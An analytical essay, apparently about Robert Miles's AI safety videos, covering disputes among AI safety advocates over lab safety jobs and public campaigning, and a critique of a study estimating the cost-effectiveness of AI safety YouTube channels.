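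Miles thought the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, got the main idea across and was ambiguous enough to be acceptable. This is odd, because the title expresses far more certainty than Miles has. He considers anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 90% overconfident. He may be more tolerant of a slogan when it comes with a whole book.

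When asked, Miles said he would press a button that created a worldwide treaty against developing more advanced general AI, provided the treaty had proper enforcement and a clear rule for when to lift it. He doubted that real politics would produce one, because people twist any large policy to their own ends. But he thought everyone, including those who think such a treaty impossible, should at least acknowledge that it would be good, because it certainly won't happen if everybody believes it can't. In 2023 he hadn't been convinced that it was even useful to ask.

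His main disagreement with Shapira was over safety jobs at AI companies. Miles's career advice video encouraged viewers to go into technical safety work and mentioned the safety teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Shapira thinks these teams help the companies present alignment as a problem that a department can handle while everyone else carries on. Miles replied that the companies exist, and would be worse if nobody inside understood the danger. He wants safety staff to be pleasant colleagues who say at lunch every day that the company is nowhere near ready and should probably stop. He also wants people who leave to break their non-disclosure agreements when the public needs to know something, and suggested a fund to pay their legal fees.

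Elmore objects strongly to this. According to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, she posted only the word "Sellout" when the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. She told Shapira in 2026 that nobody can be serious about safety and work there. She thinks technical safety work now happens only inside the companies or with their permission, so governments have to come first. She has also criticised commentators on AI, including Shapira.

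Holly Elmore accused effective altruists of lacking courage in a June 2025 entry in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a page of short posts dating from 2022. She described them as afraid to oppose AI companies and squeamish about describing the danger in words the public could understand. The complaint only partly fits Miles, who has spent his career describing the danger in plain words but also sends people to the companies.

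On the Effective Altruism Forum, Elmore called effective altruism's work on AI safety "a talent program for Anthropic". She conceded that there is useful technical work to do elsewhere, but said that in practice the people who train for it end up at the leading labs. Habryka had worried that outreach would attract people who weren't good enough, whereas Elmore worries about the capable ones. If she is right, a video that persuades a brilliant student to study alignment could do harm by sending another capable person to those labs. Neither she nor Miles offered evidence of what safety staff have changed at the labs, so it's hard to say which of them is right.

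Explaining and campaigning can support each other, however. People have to understand the danger before they will protest about it, and those who have understood it from a video may want something to do next. In *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, Soroush Pour credits Miles with educating thousands of people, many of whom now work in advocacy, policy or research, though this comes from an admiring host's introduction rather than a count.

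### After the argument reached Congress

Elmore used to spend most of her time protesting outside AI companies. In 2026 she moved from San Francisco to Washington, because her organisation, PauseAI US, now concentrates on getting voters to talk to their representatives. She told Shapira that 60 to 80% of the public supports the organisation's platform, depending on the question, and that Yudkowsky and Soares's book had clearly affected Senator Bernie Sanders, who has made the danger from AI one of his main issues.

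Many others now address the public too. The Future of Life Institute released *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)* in February 2026 and runs several public campaigns. The general press covers extinction risk as ordinary news. IBTimes UK's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Quits* (2026), for example, reported a departing researcher's warning that AI could wipe out humanity by 2030. Wright (2026) interviewed Elmore in July on topics including a "striking AI vibe shift" and whether a recent open letter had asked for too little.

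People who support a pause may not share Miles's reasons. He told Shapira in 2025 that human extinction was not among the things that polls showed people disliked about AI, and he expected any mass movement to be mostly about unemployment. Elmore has always been happy to accept supporters who are worried about jobs. But Miles pointed out that a movement about jobs would not be about the danger that worries him most. A law that protected jobs could satisfy most of the movement's members without making extinction any less likely.

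The old case for keeping quiet is much weaker now. Nobody can keep the idea of powerful AI from people who use it every day, and voters don't need the talent to do alignment research. But Habryka's concern about bad ideas has become more pressing, because a bad idea that once could have wasted a few hundred researchers' time can now become law if it is popular in Congress. That is a reason for careful people to say more in public, and to be as fussy as Miles about what they say.

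## What do the videos achieve for the money spent?

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to work out how much a dollar buys on each of the main AI safety channels. Both help give money away through Manifund, a funding website that had already backed several video makers. They wanted a common unit of measurement. Donors to global health can compare charities by the years of healthy life each saves per dollar, but donors to AI safety have very few measures like that.

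Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM). A viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person, and Abramovitch, who did most of the scoring, adjusts it like this:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. If a creator hadn't sent in figures, Abramovitch took the views and lengths from YouTube and assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. The other three terms are his own judgments:

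- **Qa, the quality of the audience.** A person picked at random from the whole world scores 1. Someone with more influence, money or talent, or someone about to choose a career, scores higher. Most audiences should score between 1 and 10, though an audience made up only of the US president might score a billion.
- **Qf, the fidelity of the message.** This is how well a video gets something important across, compared with the average Robert Miles video. If Abramovitch would swap three minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores 1/3.
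- **Qm, the alignment of the message.** This has nothing to do with AI alignment. It runs from 1, for the message the evaluator would most like viewers to hear, to −1 for its exact opposite.

Dividing by the cost gives QAVM per dollar. Abramovitch estimated that Miles's videos had 31.6 million viewer-minutes and cost $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar. He gave Miles's audience a score of 12. With the other two scores at 1, that comes to about 380 QAVM per dollar. He thought a good channel produced 150 to 300.

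Most of that comes from the 12. For comparison, Abramovitch calculated that paying people the world's average wage to watch videos would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and that YouTube advertising would buy about 8. Miles's 32 is moderately good, at three to four times either figure.

One reader thought Miles was too good to be the reference and suggested Anthropic's videos instead. Switching shouldn't change the channels' ranking, because it would multiply every channel's fidelity score by the same number, but it would affect how they compare with advertising, which has no fidelity score.

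### Miles's correction

Abramovitch had tried to reach Miles before publishing, but Miles missed the messages. He replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the study also appeared as *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (GiveWell is a charity evaluator). YouTube's figure for his channel was 46.4 million minutes watched, almost 50% more than the study's estimate. The study had also left out Computerphile, where people watch him most. Miles had the AI model Claude adapt Abramovitch's script to his Computerphile videos about AI, which added an estimated 97.3 million minutes and brought the total to about 144 million. Without his earliest videos, which no grant had paid for, the total was 121 million. He also put his costs at about $300,000, the amount he had received in grants. He concluded that the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8.

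Miles is mostly right about the audience, but his cost figure is harder to accept. Abramovitch started from the same $300,000, which he took to cover three years, and applied that rate of $100,000 a year to Miles's ten years of making videos to get $1 million. According to one reply to Miles, the $1 million was meant to include what he gave up by working unpaid or paying for things himself. Abramovitch counted this for every creator, because otherwise people could look efficient just by not paying themselves. Miles's figure leaves out his unpaid time, so it can't fairly be compared with figures that include other people's.

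Abramovitch's figures were also inconsistent. They included ten years of costs, but Miles's own channel was only about eight years old, so the costs must cover a period when he appeared only on Computerphile. An estimate that includes those costs should also count the videos he made during that period.

| What is counted | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 |
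| Own channel, YouTube's figure | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 |
| Own channel and Computerphile | 121–144 million | $1 million | 121–144 |
| Miles's version | 121–144 million | $300,000 | 404–479 |

The third row is the fairest. In it, Miles is 3.8 to 4.5 times as cost-effective as in the study, a large correction but much smaller than the one he claimed.

That row still leaves out what Computerphile spent on filming and editing, so it overstates Miles's minutes per dollar, but probably not by much. Computerphile would have to have spent roughly $3 million on his videos to bring him back down to 32 minutes per dollar, which is hard to believe for a channel where people explain things to a camera. The row also understates his figure because some of his grant money went to other projects, as another commenter pointed out.

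The study's method also favours channels that carry advertising. Abramovitch subtracts a channel's income from its costs, so the podcast Cognitive Revolution, which cost about $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, counts as costing $250,000, which triples its score. A channel that broke even would have an infinite score, and Abramovitch admits that the podcast "somewhat breaks" his formulas. The subtraction makes sense for a donor who wants donations to achieve as much as possible, but it puts Miles at a disadvantage for avoiding advertising.

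All these figures are averages over past work, as Abramovitch acknowledges, but a funder needs to know what the next grant would achieve. For Miles the two could be very different, because his old videos keep getting views at no further cost, and another $60,000 might not produce many more videos if his standards limit his output more than his budget does.

### Who came in through the videos

Abramovitch scored Miles's audience so highly because of an informal poll. Over about three days, he asked roughly 50 people who their favourite AI safety creator was, or which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first, which surprised Abramovitch because other channels get more views. Three said they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Abramovitch thinks the score of 12 may be too low.

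He met about 46 of the 50 respondents at Mox, a San Francisco venue that Manifund uses, or at a gathering called Taco Tuesday. The rest were acquaintances who work in AI safety. He granted that this biased the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety. The bigger problem is that he asked who the respondents watch, whereas Qa depends on who watches Miles. A channel watched by fifty AI researchers and ten million teenagers could have done just as well in this poll.

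Michaël Trazzi, who runs the channel The Inside View and posts AI safety clips on TikTok, objected that people think of Miles first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and one of the few who show their face. Trazzi had a stake in this because he had scored badly, but his objection is good. Rational Animations scored only 4 for its audience, although Miles narrates it.

Miles still recruited these three people, even if being first helped him. If they were the only ones, each cost about $333,000. Abramovitch found them within days in one city, so there are almost certainly more, which would make the cost per person lower. But nobody knows how many of them would have found the field anyway, and a new channel with the same money might recruit fewer people now that viewers have many other channels to choose from.

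Habryka guessed in 2020 that Miles's channel might account for more than 15% of the past year's newcomers to alignment. An early 2021 survey of people interested in AI safety gives this some support. It was run by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the organiser estimated from when the answers arrived that half the respondents came from Miles's audience. His viewers were evidently willing to do more than watch, though filling in a questionnaire takes far less commitment than changing careers. The organiser also remembered that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that already existed but that they had never heard of. That fits Miles's worry at the time that his channel gave viewers no obvious next step.

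A survey by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy is less favourable. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* says that the survey, in late 2020, asked about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work on the long-term future, what had helped them get there. Among the items the survey listed, respondents gave organisations 60 to 70% of the credit, and books, blog posts and other content 20 to 30%. The writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer were among the strongest influences, but Miles was not on that list.

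The survey is fairly weak evidence against Miles. Open Philanthropy mostly invited people it or its advisers already knew, Rose published only some of the results, and most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018, when Miles's channel was new or didn't exist. If Miles is right that people credit the most prestigious source they can, a survey like this will also understate the influence of video. Abramovitch's poll didn't have this bias, because he asked specifically about YouTubers.

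### Changing minds

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about extinction risks, has tried to measure persuasion directly. Its first study surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people before and after they read an article or watched a video. Each person listed the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. The researchers counted a person's awareness as having increased if they added AI to their list or moved it higher. On average, 40% of people did so, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos worked better than articles.

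The group's founder, replying to Abramovitch, gave an average "persistent conversion rate" of 22% across its work and estimated that it had converted 1.8 million people. Multiplying Miles's audience by 22% would be a mistake, because the surveys paid strangers to take part, while Miles's viewers choose to watch him and many already agree with him. Anyone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction is also likely to mention AI when asked about extinction. There was no comparison group, and the researchers counted negative changes as no effect, so people whose answers varied by chance could count as converts. The first study didn't follow anyone up, relying instead on earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects last.

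The news has been changing minds too. The Observatory's surveys found that 7% of Americans listed AI unprompted in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Otto gives the latest figure as 24% in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, but warns that the method is rough and that some participants don't take the questions seriously. Even so, a growing share of the people who find a video about AI risk would have come across the idea without it.

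The most recent test was a live event at Harvard in March 2026, where the audience heard a 13-minute talk by Soares, followed by a longer conversation and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after the event. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average, and those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

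Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers, and an audience that starts at 50% is not typical. But everyone attended the same event, so the difference between newcomers and the rest suggests that a subscriber's tenth video about AI risk does less to change their mind than the first.

### Long videos and short ones

Counting minutes may be the wrong approach if the hundredth minute somebody watches matters far less than the first. Michael Dickens suspected this in a comment on the Forum version of the study, and ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 views per dollar. AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, came second with 36, and Miles came seventh out of ten with 7.

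That 7 appears to be based on the original estimate, which put costs at $1 million and left out his Computerphile videos. By the script's figures, people spent about three times as long watching him on Computerphile as on his own channel. If the videos on both channels are of similar length, including Computerphile would give him about 29 views per dollar and put him fifth, still far behind TikTok.

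The dispute is about how much more an hour of video is worth than two minutes. Under Abramovitch's formula, it is worth 30 times as much. When a commenter asked him to choose between 100 million people watching a two-minute introduction and 4 million watching an hour, he wasn't sure, but he was fairly confident that he would prefer the hour if 5 or 6 million people watched it. That makes an hour-long view worth roughly 17 to 25 two-minute views, so by his own judgment his formula slightly overrates long videos. Dickens suggested using the logarithm of the minutes, which would make the hour worth only about six short views.

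Drew Spartz, who makes the channel AI Species, said that a view of a long video earns 10 to 100 times as much advertising revenue as a view of a short clip. He also thinks short-form creators have very little power to get their viewers to do anything. But his figures show diminishing returns to length. A 40-minute video earned him about $7 per thousand views, and a 10-minute one about $4. The diminishing returns are partly due to how many advertisements YouTube chooses to show.

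Experiments don't settle whether longer exposure has more effect. In a pilot by Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79% said they were more concerned afterwards. This shows that a few minutes can have an effect, but not what an hour would have done. The Existential Risk Observatory found a small positive correlation between a video's length and the share of people it moved, but it tested only a handful of videos, including a CNN clip that did much better than its length would predict.

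The videos' value for money probably depends on their purpose. A short clip may be enough to tell somebody that AI could be dangerous, and one commenter argued that it also leads YouTube or TikTok to recommend more videos on the subject. But the researchers Miles hopes to recruit need to understand the problem well enough to work on it. Abramovitch said that people often engage with effective altruism's material for one to three years before making a big career change. Clips of 45 seconds can't provide all of that engagement, though one may start it.

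### Watching and doing

Another commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a charity hands out, when donors care about how many cases of malaria the nets prevent. Percy, another critic of the study, makes interactive films that ask viewers questions as they watch. In one of his workshops, the share of people who thought the AI revolution was as important as the evolution of humans rose from about 10% to about 40%. Percy made the workshop himself, and the figure measures opinion rather than action.

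*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages on 1,063 people in which existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. A video could therefore convince somebody that AI might kill everyone without getting them to act.

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) proposed counting what viewers do. Siliconversations, a small channel, made a video solely to get people to email their representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Rational Animations made a video with ControlAI, which built the emailing tool, and got 1.4 million views but far fewer emails, less than one for every 700 views.

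By this measure, most of Miles's older videos would score close to zero. Trazzi admits the measure may be short-sighted, since some videos are the first step in a career change that takes years. The measure also favours advocacy over explanation. Emails are easy to count, but each takes only seconds to send, and gaining one good researcher may matter more than a great many emails.

In *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context*, from December 2025, 80,000 Hours' video team put the cost of its first two long videos at 11 and 39 cents per hour watched, including staff time. That is about 545 and 154 minutes per dollar, and the second figure is close to the 121 to 144 that Miles gets with Computerphile included. But the team thought an hour of watching could be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the charity's website, a hundredfold range that is much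 wider than the gap between Miles and Abramovitch. The team also said it had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour.

A student at Berkeley has asked for $14,800 on Manifund to show AI safety videos to groups of ten people and test how well they understand them. That would help replace Abramovitch's fidelity scores with measurements, but it wouldn't show whether anyone changed careers. Trazzi suggested a cheaper test that might show this. Miles's career advice video links to 80,000 Hours's advice service, so the charity could check whether more people came to it after the video went online.
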